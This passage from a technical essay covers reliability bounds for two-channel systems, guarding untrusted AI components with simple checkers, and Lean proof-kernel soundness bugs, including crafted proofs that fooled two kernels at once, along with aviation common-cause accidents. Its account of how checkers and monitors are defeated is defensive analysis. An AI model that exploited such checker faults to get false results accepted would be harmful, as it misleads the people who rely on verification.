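In the simplest version, the assessor multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, and 95% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 100. The assessor can then be at least 90% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10 million. The doubts add because, in the worst case, the two claims are never both wrong.

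The same beliefs give a very different bound, about 0.05, on the probability that the system will fail on the next demand. The assessor has set no limit on how bad things could be if the claims are wrong, so the calculation has to allow for a 5% chance that A always fails and B is certainly imperfect.

The bound improves greatly if the assessor can also rule out the extremes. Suppose the assessor is certain that A fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000 and that B's probability of imperfection is no more than 1 in 10. Littlewood and Povyakalo report a bound of 1 in 100,000, but one term in their calculation is 100 times too large. Their formula gives 5.1 in a million, about half the bound they report.

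Another of their results supports the habit, which they have heard assessors describe, of multiplying pessimistic figures to allow for a possible link. The product is safe if the assessor first raises each estimate by one standard deviation. In the example of the clear and confusing requirements, this gives 3.2 in 100,000, about twice the true figure of 1.64.

A fourth bound in the same paper is unsafe because its proof leaves out the possibility that a small part of the doubt falls on the worst possible values. For an assessor who holds the original 95% beliefs and is also sure that the average value of each quantity is no higher than the figure claimed for it, the bound is 2 in a million. A corrected formula in Zhao and colleagues' paper gives 3 in 10,000 for the same beliefs, which is 150 times higher.

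### Testing for perfection

Testing is a poor way to establish that B is perfect, because a program that fails once in a trillion demands will also pass any practical number of tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a failure rate below some very small ε. They suggest choosing ε so that a failure is unlikely during the system's life. For a reactor that makes two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of about 1 in 10,000 gives 99% confidence of no failure.

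If *p*_B is now the probability that B is *not* quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ ε(1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B

With 1 in 1,000 for A, 1 in 100 for B and an ε of one in a million, this is 1.1 in 100,000, slightly more than the original bound. With the reactor's ε of 1 in 10,000, it is 11 in 100,000. A larger ε is easier to support by testing, but it limits how low the bound can go.

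Zhao and colleagues illustrate what testing can achieve with figures loosely based on Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which six of 27 programs never failed. From that result, an assessor might believe that at least 22% of such programs are perfect. The table gives the highest probability that B falls short of each standard after passing a series of tests, with an ε of one in a million.

| Tests without a failure | B is not perfect | B is not quasi-perfect |
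|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| 100,000 | 76.0% | 74.1% |
| 10 million | 76.0% | 0.014% |

The middle column stops improving because the remaining doubt is about programs that fail too rarely for tests to expose. The last column falls sharply only when the number of tests is well above 1/ε, which is one million here. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is modest for realistic amounts of testing, so an assessor who has to show that B is perfect must rely mainly on proof and analysis.

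Assessors should also be careful about what they conclude when A fails in testing. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, points out that the second step of the derivation has a strange implication. If an imperfect B always fails when A does, then B is either perfect or at least as unreliable as A. So if A fails a test that B passes, B must be perfect, because an imperfect B would have failed too. A single failure of A would then make the assessor certain that the system will never fail.

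Popov proves that the assumption remains conservative as long as neither subsystem fails in testing, but can become optimistic once one does. It is safe for calculating the bound, but assessors shouldn't use it to learn about B from A's failures.

### Monitors and false alarms

In many systems, A does all the work and B only monitors it. If A violates a safety condition, B raises an alarm, and other systems stop using A's output. Littlewood and Rushby show that a similar bound applies. The rate of failures that B misses is at most A's failure rate multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, plus the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor.

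The monitor also creates a new risk of false alarms. Channel A cannot prevent them, however reliable it is. Littlewood and Rushby therefore give the monitor a second probability of imperfection, for false alarms, and multiply it by the rate at which an imperfect monitor would raise them.

Suppose A violates a safety condition once in 10,000 hours. The monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a flaw that lets it miss violations, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of having one that causes a false alarm every 1,000 hours. If we ignore shared sensors, the system is expected to miss at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and raise one false alarm in a million. The monitor prevents almost all of the 100 dangerous failures that A would otherwise cause in a million hours, so it is worth having unless a false alarm does about 100 times as much harm as a dangerous failure.

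False alarms can do serious harm. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft had rolled at more than 40 degrees per second, which the designers of a monitor had considered impossible in flight. The monitor therefore treated the readings as a sign of a faulty data bus and reset the bus, which blanked the displays.

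Measures to prevent false alarms can also disable a monitor. In February 2005, two of the four engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one the system rated healthier had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel level and could generate a warning, but the flight warning computer discarded that warning unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which would have given a much earlier warning and probably few false alarms.

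### Perfect at the wrong task

The monitor on the A300 did exactly what its specification required. This suggests an objection to the approach. A program can be perfect only relative to its specification, which may be wrong.

Littlewood and Rushby anticipate part of this objection. They define perfection as the absence of critical failures in the real system, so a program with a valid proof is still imperfect if the proof addresses the wrong requirement. Doubts about the specification must therefore be included in *p*_B, or in *C* if A's developers could have made the same mistake (see "Shared inputs and shared specifications"). This makes the mathematics correct, but the assessor has to estimate how likely the specification is to be wrong, and a proof of the program cannot provide that estimate.

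They also accept that some mismatches don't fit the definition. A roll-rate limit is a good test for a faulty bus in normal flight but not in a stall. Because how well a condition matches the danger it stands for varies from one demand to the next, the match is a matter of reliability, and dependent failures are again a problem. Suppose B is certain to apply its rule correctly, but the rule misses the danger on 2% of demands, while A fails on one in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the system fails on 2 demands in 100,000. If all of A's failures occur within that 2%, the system fails on one in 1,000.

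Making B simpler can make this problem worse. A one-line program that enforces only a maximum dose would almost certainly do that job perfectly, but it would accept any wrong dose below the maximum. A rule that calculates the correct dose would catch those errors, but it needs the patient's weight and kidney results and has more places where a fault could occur.

### Demands that seek out faults

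The bound also assumes that demands arise independently of the subsystems' faults. Zhao and colleagues treat each demand as a random draw with the same probabilities as in real use, so A's failure rate applies only while those probabilities hold. If the hospital starts using its dose model on a children's ward and the model's failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000. B's probability of imperfection stays the same if the original analysis covered children.

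An attacker who looks for inputs that defeat both subsystems breaks the third step of the derivation. The attacker strikes only if B has a fault to exploit, so B's imperfection and A's failure become correlated. In the worst case, the bound rises to *p*_B alone, or 1 in 100. The bound is still useful, because no input can defeat a perfect B. If B were reliable but imperfect, the attacker would need to find only one input on which both subsystems fail.

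About 3,000 random tests without a failure give 95% confidence that A fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, but only if the tests are independent. For a reactor, Zhao and colleagues count the whole episode from leaving safe operation to shutdown as one demand. By the same reasoning, 3,000 camera frames from one car journey count as far fewer than 3,000 independent demands.

### Guarding a learned subsystem

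The bound suits learned subsystems because it does not require anyone to understand how A works. Engineers can estimate A's failure rate by testing it from the outside, and the rest of the argument depends on B. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend this kind of design in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They consider it "intrinsically difficult" to make the AI itself trustworthy, and would instead treat it as an untrusted black box and have conventional software of proven quality check it while it runs. Their two-page position paper gives no failure rates, so it does not show how much safety a real system would gain.

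They also recognise its main limitation. Conventional software can check whether a planned path crosses an obstacle, but finding the obstacle in a camera image usually takes a learned model. If A and B share that model, its mistakes are a common cause of failure, and B's perfection does not reduce them. If B has its own model, B is too complex for anyone to claim that it may be perfect. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for AI-based checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable, but greater reliability is a claim about the checker's failure rate, so the product bound no longer applies.

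For two fallible subsystems, Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* starts instead from the assessor's probability that the pair fails together no more often than independence would predict. Suppose each subsystem fails on one demand in 1,000, and the assessor is 90% sure that the pair is no worse than independent. In the remaining 10% of cases, the two might always fail together, so the upper bound on the pair's probability of failure is about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million for independent failures.

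Bloomfield and Rushby note that conventional software can check the results of some tasks that only AI can perform. A possibly perfect B is most realistic for these tasks, because checking an answer can take far less code than finding it. The clearest case is mathematical proof, where the checking program can be small enough to come close to perfection (see "Machine-written proofs and independent proof checkers").

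## Machine-written proofs and independent proof checkers

Finding a proof of a hard theorem can take decades, but checking one only means confirming that each step follows from what came before. A fairly small program can do that if the proof is in a formal language. AI models now write many such proofs, so a learned subsystem proposes a proof and a symbolic one accepts or rejects it. In 2026, people also used AI models to search the checkers for faults, and their findings are some of the best evidence available on what a second checker adds.

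### What a kernel does

Lean is a programming language in which people also write mathematics. In its logic, a statement is a *type*, meaning a description of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The part of Lean called the *kernel* checks a proof by checking that the object has the right type. The rest of the system helps people write proofs and expands them into fully explicit *proof terms*. It can contain faults without letting a bad proof through, as long as the kernel is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a contradiction.

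Lean stores the whole proof term, so anyone can recheck it later with a different program. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as a reason for keeping the terms, and says rechecking is more important than ever now that AI systems generate large proofs. The slides of a Lean (2026) talk list several independent kernels: the official one in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. Lean's developers also run a public test site, the Kernel Arena. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that it had 36 checkers by December 2026.

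A kernel only accepts or rejects a proof, so if two kernels both fail on a bad proof, they both accept it and falsely agree. A second kernel is therefore useful only if it fails on different proofs. This is why Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, the Arena's entry for one Rust kernel, stresses that kiota is not a modified copy of nanoda. Kiota also computes two pieces of information that other checkers can read from the exported proof file, so a mistake in those fields would not affect it.

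The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI output. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, exports the proof term to a plain data file, and runs proof-checking kernels on that file, where malicious code in the original can't interfere with them. It approves a proof only if every kernel it runs accepts it.

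Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, according to the published version of *Lean4Lean*, Mario Carneiro's paper on the checker of that name. But the move to Lean 4 made the old external checkers unusable. It also added features to the logic that Carneiro's earlier consistency proof did not cover, including *nested inductive types*, as *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its objects, and it is nested if the definition uses the type inside another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees.

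In 2026, AI models became good at finding faults in kernels. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the notes for a release on 22 July, describes a fault that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel make the kernel accept any theorem. The fault did not affect Comparator.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

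Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof.

The proof was worthless. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including both the Collatz conjecture and its opposite. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, explains what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Two unrelated bugs had let the proof through:

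1. To process a nested inductive type, the official kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. If the original type had a parameter that none of its objects used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what someone had put there. A proof could hide a meaningless expression in that position.
2. Nanoda did check that position. But when an expression picked one field out of a structure, the old version of nanoda did not check that the expression named the right type of structure.

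The disproof contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, and it placed that expression in the one position that the official kernel did not check. Neither bug alone would have let the disproof past both kernels.

Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and its developers fixed it, a week before Gopinathan reported the bug in the official checker. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. If it had, the two bugs were still unrelated in the code, but the checkers did not fail together by chance. An ordinary proof would hardly ever trigger both bugs, but someone who knows about both can write one that does (see "When one subsystem is trained or tested against the other").

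Lean4lean had the official kernel's bug too, because Carneiro had ported its handling of inductive types from that kernel. Lean4lean is different code in a different language, but this part was close to a copy. A single bug could therefore have misled a user who checked a proof with both kernels. A majority vote would also have failed, because these two kernels would have outvoted an up-to-date nanoda, which would have rejected the disproof. Comparator's rule that every kernel must accept a proof is the right one here, since refusing a good proof for a day does much less harm than announcing a false theorem.

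The developers fixed the official kernel within an hour of the report. Some people suggested restricting the feature that had let the proof send its definition directly to the kernel, since Lean's normal input route would have caught the bad expression. De Moura rejected this because the kernel's soundness must not depend on an untrusted part of the system working correctly. An attacker could also bypass that part by writing Lean's compiled files directly.

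### Paulson's spare car

Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on the rival proof assistant Isabelle for decades, reached a harsher conclusion. Two days after Gopinathan's report, he wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he was "not aware of a single instance" of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proof terms to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't start either.

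In Paulson's view, the car in the analogy broke down because of the weight of the spare. Systems like Isabelle do not need to store proof terms, because only a small kernel can create theorems and each operation it offers is a rule of logic. These systems also build inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in that construction cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel treats inductive types as basic, which makes it larger, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel.

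Two days after his post, de Moura published evidence against the first part. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search the official kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The search found more programming mistakes that could let bad proofs past the official kernel, but nanoda rejected all the proofs that exploited them.

This is good evidence that the two kernels have different faults, but there is little of it. De Moura lists six corrections. If each fixed one mistake and the six were typical, nanoda could still miss up to 39% of such mistakes, at 95% confidence. Breitner reports that researchers also found bugs in other Lean checkers that summer.

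Paulson's narrower claim about the past is harder to refute. The AI search led the developers to the six mistakes, and no disagreement by nanoda about a real proof had revealed them. But the lack of past catches doesn't show much, because people who are honestly trying to prove a theorem seldom write the strange definitions that trigger these bugs. Even a perfect second checker would have had almost nothing to catch, so its record of agreement would have looked the same as a useless checker's.

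Paulson's argument for smaller kernels is stronger, and Lean's developers are acting on much the same concern by simplifying the kernel's logic. Arthur Adjedj is also working on simpler kernels. Joachim Breitner, one of the developers, wrote a tool that constructs any inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the construction obeys the usual rules. This is close to what Paulson recommends, except that Lean keeps the proof terms. Small kernels and stored proofs are compatible. A small kernel is less likely to have a fault, and if it does have one, a stored proof lets someone else look for the consequences. Paulson notes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs, and he recommends the simpler systems HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

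### Checkers that come with a proof

More kernels make it less likely that all of them share a fault, but never rule it out. Breitner wanted a kernel with a proof that it could not accept a contradiction. He first modified nanoda to justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system, but this was too slow for practical use. It would also have shown only that each accepted proof was good, not that the checker was sound in general. The eventual result was con-leche, a kernel written in Lean with a single proof that covers every input.

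De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the AI model Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof, under heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof interprets Lean's types as sets and shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a *model*, meaning an interpretation in set theory under which they all hold. No model can make a contradiction true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one.

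This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. It also answers a separate worry, that Lean's logic might be contradictory, in which case every correctly written kernel would accept the same false theorems. The answer depends on the consistency of the set theory used in the proof, which nobody can prove without assuming something at least as strong. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) states that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent when one adds infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sets so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. The paper also shows that Lean's logic and this extended set theory prove exactly the same statements in second-order arithmetic, a language for talking about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

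The proof is somewhat circular because the official kernel checked it. A fault in that kernel could have let through a false proof that con-leche is consistent. However, other kernels can recheck the proof, and the Arena lists con-leche among the developments that kiota has accepted.

A proof about a program also assumes that the computer runs the program as written. Lean's compiler turns con-leche into machine code, and Lean's runtime does its arithmetic and manages its memory. A fault in either could make con-leche accept something that the algorithm would reject. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) illustrates the danger with an error the firm found outside the kernel, in Lean's low-level function for cutting up strings of text. The firm used the error to write a tiny, meaningless "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean displayed the blue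 marks that indicate a checked theorem beside it.

To guard against such faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. Lean and Rust are very unlikely to share the same compiler or runtime fault, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against this kind of error.

Con-leche and con-ron deliberately share an algorithm, so their agreement is evidence only about the layers below that algorithm. If the algorithm were wrong because of a gap in the consistency proof, con-ron would reproduce the error. Nanoda has no consistency proof, but it remains useful because Chris Bailey wrote it separately.

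| Fault | Does con-leche rule it out? | What else protects against it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming mistake in the kernel | Yes | Separately written kernels such as nanoda |
| Contradiction in Lean's logic | Yes, if the set theory is consistent | Nothing that another kernel for the same logic can add |
| Fault in Lean's compiler or runtime | No | Con-ron and nanoda, which use Rust's |
| False consistency proof that the official kernel accepted | No | Other kernels that recheck the proof |
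| Wrong theorem statement | No | Comparison with a trusted statement, and people who read it |

Its proof makes con-leche a better candidate than most programs for the possibly perfect subsystem in Littlewood and Rushby's product bound (see "A checker simple enough to be perfect"). It is also fast. De Moura reports that it checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Lean began shipping with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean in October 2026, and a single command runs them all.

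Carneiro has been working for years on a proof for lean4lean too. At the time of the Collatz incident, the proof did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura says that completing that part would have exposed the bug. Lean4lean's resemblance to the official kernel makes it a poor independent check, but it also makes verifying lean4lean more useful, because an error found that way is likely to be in the official kernel as well.

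### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody could read that much in a day, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

The communities based their decision on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He advises asking them about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI system wrote:

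1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in the official kernel?

The second question can be hard to answer because large proofs need powerful computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that the code compiled, and they all obtained the same exported proof file.

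A successful compile is not enough, however. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the code was compiled with Lean 4.33.1, the last stable release with the string fault that Trail of Bits had found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, therefore also ran separate checkers on the result. By the evening of 20 November he had these verdicts:

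| Checker | Language | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the export after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, development version | Lean | Accepted the export after about 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted all modules, five of them after Sutherland raised a step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36 | Lean and Rust | Declined |

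In the last row, the shipped versions stopped without a verdict because they did not support one type that the proof uses. This is not a disagreement, and it is no evidence for or against the proof. By the next day, the communities could list con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof, along with several written by third parties.

Nanoda and con-leche both read the exported file, so a fault in the export program could have affected both. The official kernel and lean4lean worked from the compiled modules instead, so such a fault is unlikely to explain why all four accepted the proof. Claude was another possible common cause. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Claude also wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. But Bailey's nanoda and the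 official kernel do not depend on con-leche, and many other people reproduced the compilation.

Buzzard's third question matters because a change to what a name means could go unnoticed in 17 million lines. A theorem called `RiemannHypothesis` proves nothing of interest if the code has redefined that term. The communities wrote a separate file, called a *challenge*, that states the theorem without a proof and imports only Mathlib. Comparator then checked that the theorem Alpöge had proved was identical to the one in the challenge, including every definition it relies on. The comparison mode in Breitner's con-leche, a separate implementation of the same check, gave the same result. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copies of 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte.

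These checks show that Alpöge proved Mathlib's statement. Buzzard's first question is whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis, and the communities answered that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the definition. In that two-line definition, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. A number theorist can compare that with a textbook in a minute, but checking the underlying definition of the zeta function takes longer.

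### What no number of kernels can check

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean compiles this statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive.

Nobody can prove this version, so anyone who tried would eventually notice the mistake. But it is easy to disprove, and every kernel would be right to accept the disproof. Its author could then announce a machine-checked "disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem". Unlike the Collatz disproof, this one would not need a kernel bug, so running all 36 checkers in the Arena would not catch the mistake.

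A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. For example, if a theorem's conditions contradict each other, no numbers satisfy them, so any conclusion follows.

Sometimes the Lean theorem is correct but not the one readers have in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with such code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper could easily assume that it does.

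A wrong label can have the same effect. In February 2026, someone announced a solution to a problem that a collection of formal statements had wrongly tagged as open research. Paul Lezeau pointed out in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of Lean users' discussions, that the statement was only a trivial upper bound already in the literature.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* compares the two kinds of error directly by applying Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind a website written by instances of an AI model. Six kernels accepted all 26 files. But when AI agents compared the site's text with the Lean statements, they found many mismatches, and thirteen sentences that claimed more than the files proved were corrected. The agents may have made mistakes, and one website is a small sample, but the kernels' agreement revealed none of these errors.

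The statement also becomes harder to read as the mathematics becomes more advanced. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the theorem's statement, including the 26 exceptional cases called sporadic groups. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

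He says that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is reasonable evidence against some mistakes. If the code's definition of one sporadic group actually described a different group, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and a sound kernel would reject any proof of it. But if a definition were loose enough to cover extra groups as well as the right one, the theorem would still be true and the kernel would still accept the proof. Someone would have to read the definitions to find that mistake.

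## Shared inputs and shared specifications

Proof checkers can all work correctly and still accept a misstated theorem, because the mistake is in the statement itself. Similarly, any two subsystems that rely on the same data, rules or reading of a sentence can agree on a wrong result, however differently they work inside.

### One wrong weight

Suppose a nurse weighs the 60 kg patient with poor kidneys in pounds and types 132 into a field meant for kilograms. The rules program multiplies 132 by 10, halves the result because of the kidneys and returns 660 mg. The learned model, which was trained on many patients of that weight, returns nearly the same figure. The order goes through at more than twice the correct dose of 300 mg. Neither subsystem has a fault, and both would have been right for a patient who weighed 132 kg.

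The wrong weight is a *common cause*, meaning one fault, input or assumption that makes several subsystems fail together. Hard demands also make subsystems fail together, but each subsystem then makes its own mistake, which it might have avoided. A common cause involves only one mistake, usually made before either subsystem starts work. An engineer can often tell the two apart by asking whether one correction would fix both answers. Correcting the weight would fix both, but if the patient instead had a rare disease that the model had hardly seen and the rules did not cover, someone would have to improve each subsystem separately.

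The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suppose that in one hospital 1% of records are hard, and each subsystem has an independent 50% chance of failing on each of them. In another hospital no record is hard, but 0.25% contain a wrong weight, and both subsystems fail on all of those. In both hospitals, both subsystems fail on 25 records in 10,000.

| Records per 10,000 on which every subsystem fails | Hard records | Wrong weights |
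|---|---|---|
| Two subsystems | 25 | 25 |
| Two better subsystems, each half as likely to fail on a hard record | 6.25 | 25 |
| Three subsystems | 12.5 | 25 |
| Ten subsystems | 0.1 | 25 |

Improving the subsystems or adding more of them helps only the first hospital. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a record with a wrong weight has a difficulty of 1, because every program that relies on the weight will fail.

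Some cases fall between the two. For example, most of the logic questions that GPT-4 and the theorem prover both got wrong were ambiguous or wrongly specified. If the answer key is wrong, two sound methods will both be marked wrong, so the faulty key is a common cause. A merely ambiguous question is closer to a hard demand, because each method still has some chance of choosing the reading the examiner intended.

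Subsystems that read different data have some protection against an error in an input they share. The rules program uses only the weight and the kidney results, but the model reads the whole record, which may include a note that the patient is thin and frail. If the model gives that note enough importance, it may recommend a lower dose, and the disagreement will send the order to a pharmacist.

### Two frozen sensors

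On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew was checking its systems. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), a conference paper by two investigators from the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, describes the accident.

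The aircraft had three sensors that measured its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall. The flight-control computers used the measurements to keep pilots from stalling the aircraft.

Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without protecting the sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze while the aircraft cruised at 32,000 feet. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* records that neither sensor moved again before the crash. James Albright's case study, which quotes the BEA's final report at length, says they stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, though the Flight Safety Foundation's account gives the second figure as 3.7.

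The readings matched because both sensors froze within about two minutes of each other in steady flight, when the true angle was hardly changing. The readings were also correct at that moment. As long as the aircraft kept cruising at that angle, a comparison of all three sensors would have shown no discrepancy, and the crew received no warning.

The aviation blog satcom.guru (2019) describes the accident as two failed sensors outvoting the one good one. A similar incident in 2014 shows how that can happen. It involved an A321, a longer version of the same aircraft, and BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from the German accident investigation bureau, gives the manufacturer's explanation of the voting rule:

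1. The flight-control computers continuously compare each of the three angles with the average of all three.
2. If one angle differs from the average by more than a set threshold, the computers reject the unit that supplied it.
3. As long as they have not rejected unit 1 or unit 2, the computers use only the angles from those two units in their further calculations.

Suppose sensors 1 and 2 are stuck at 4 degrees and the aircraft slows until the true angle is 16 degrees. The average of the three readings is 8 degrees, which is 8 degrees from the good sensor's reading and 4 degrees from the stuck ones. Whatever the true angle, the good sensor is always twice as far from the average as the two stuck together, so it reaches the rejection threshold first. Once the computers reject it, they are left with the two stuck sensors, which agree exactly.

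"Outvoting" is also not quite the right word under this rule, because the computers were not using the third sensor's angle even before they rejected it. The sensor served only to help expose a fault in one of the other two, and it could do so only if those two disagreed.

At Perpignan, the crew decided to test the stall protection at about 4,000 feet, although the Airbus manual specified 14,000 feet for the low-speed check. The captain reduced thrust and waited for the protection to activate, but it never did because the two sensors it depended on were still stuck at the cruising angle. The stall warning still used the good sensor and went off close to the correct angle. By then, however, the automatic trim had moved the tailplane to its full nose-up position. The captain did not move it back, and he lost control after applying full thrust. The low altitude and the crew's lack of training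 for such a flight also contributed to the accident.

In the 2014 incident, the same kind of failure activated the protection when it wasn't needed. The A321 was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board when sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees. The protection activates at a lower angle as the aircraft's Mach number rises, and that angle fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were close to a stall, and it was soon losing 4,000 feet a minute. The computers rejected the good sensor about a minute later.

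Because the sensors disagreed, the crew then received a fault message that wrongly identified sensor 3. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off its unit if necessary, but switching it off made no difference. The technicians later looked at the measured angles and suspected that the two matching sensors had frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the system dropped the stall protection and the aircraft flew normally again. By then, the pilots had been pulling back on the sidestick for almost an hour to keep the aircraft level.

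One comparison on the Perpignan flight did detect the problem. One flight computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The two estimates diverged, which triggered a message to check the weight, but nobody noticed the message. The comparison worked because the fuel-based estimate did not depend on the frozen sensors. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, acknowledges that common causes have produced consistent errors in air data that existing cross-checks did not detect, and it has commissioned research into better methods.

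### A protocol that both follow

Two subsystems can also share a mistaken specification. The hospital's rules program implements the dosing protocol, and the learned model may have been trained on thousands of prescriptions by doctors who followed the same protocol. If a misprint changed the protocol's dose from 5 mg per kilogram to 10, both subsystems will recommend twice the right dose. Their agreement is good evidence that they follow the protocol, but it is no evidence that the protocol is right.

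An ambiguous protocol can do the same damage without containing an error. "Body weight" could mean a patient's actual weight or the ideal weight for the patient's height. For a patient who weighs 120 kg and has an ideal weight of 70 kg, the dose is 1,200 mg by actual weight and 700 mg by ideal weight. If the programmer asked one of the hospital's doctors which was meant, and the model learned from the same doctors, both subsystems will use the same weight, even if it is the wrong one. A model can also attach the wrong meaning to a concept during training, as the section "When one subsystem is trained or tested against the other" discusses.

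### One misreading, two answers

A solver or rules engine cannot read an English protocol. Someone has to translate it into a formal language, and language models now do much of this *formalization*. Suppose the protocol includes this sentence: "Give the full dose only if the kidneys are healthy." In logic, this becomes:

full dose → healthy kidneys

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". A model that misreads "only if" as "if" will write the formula the wrong way round:

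healthy kidneys → full dose

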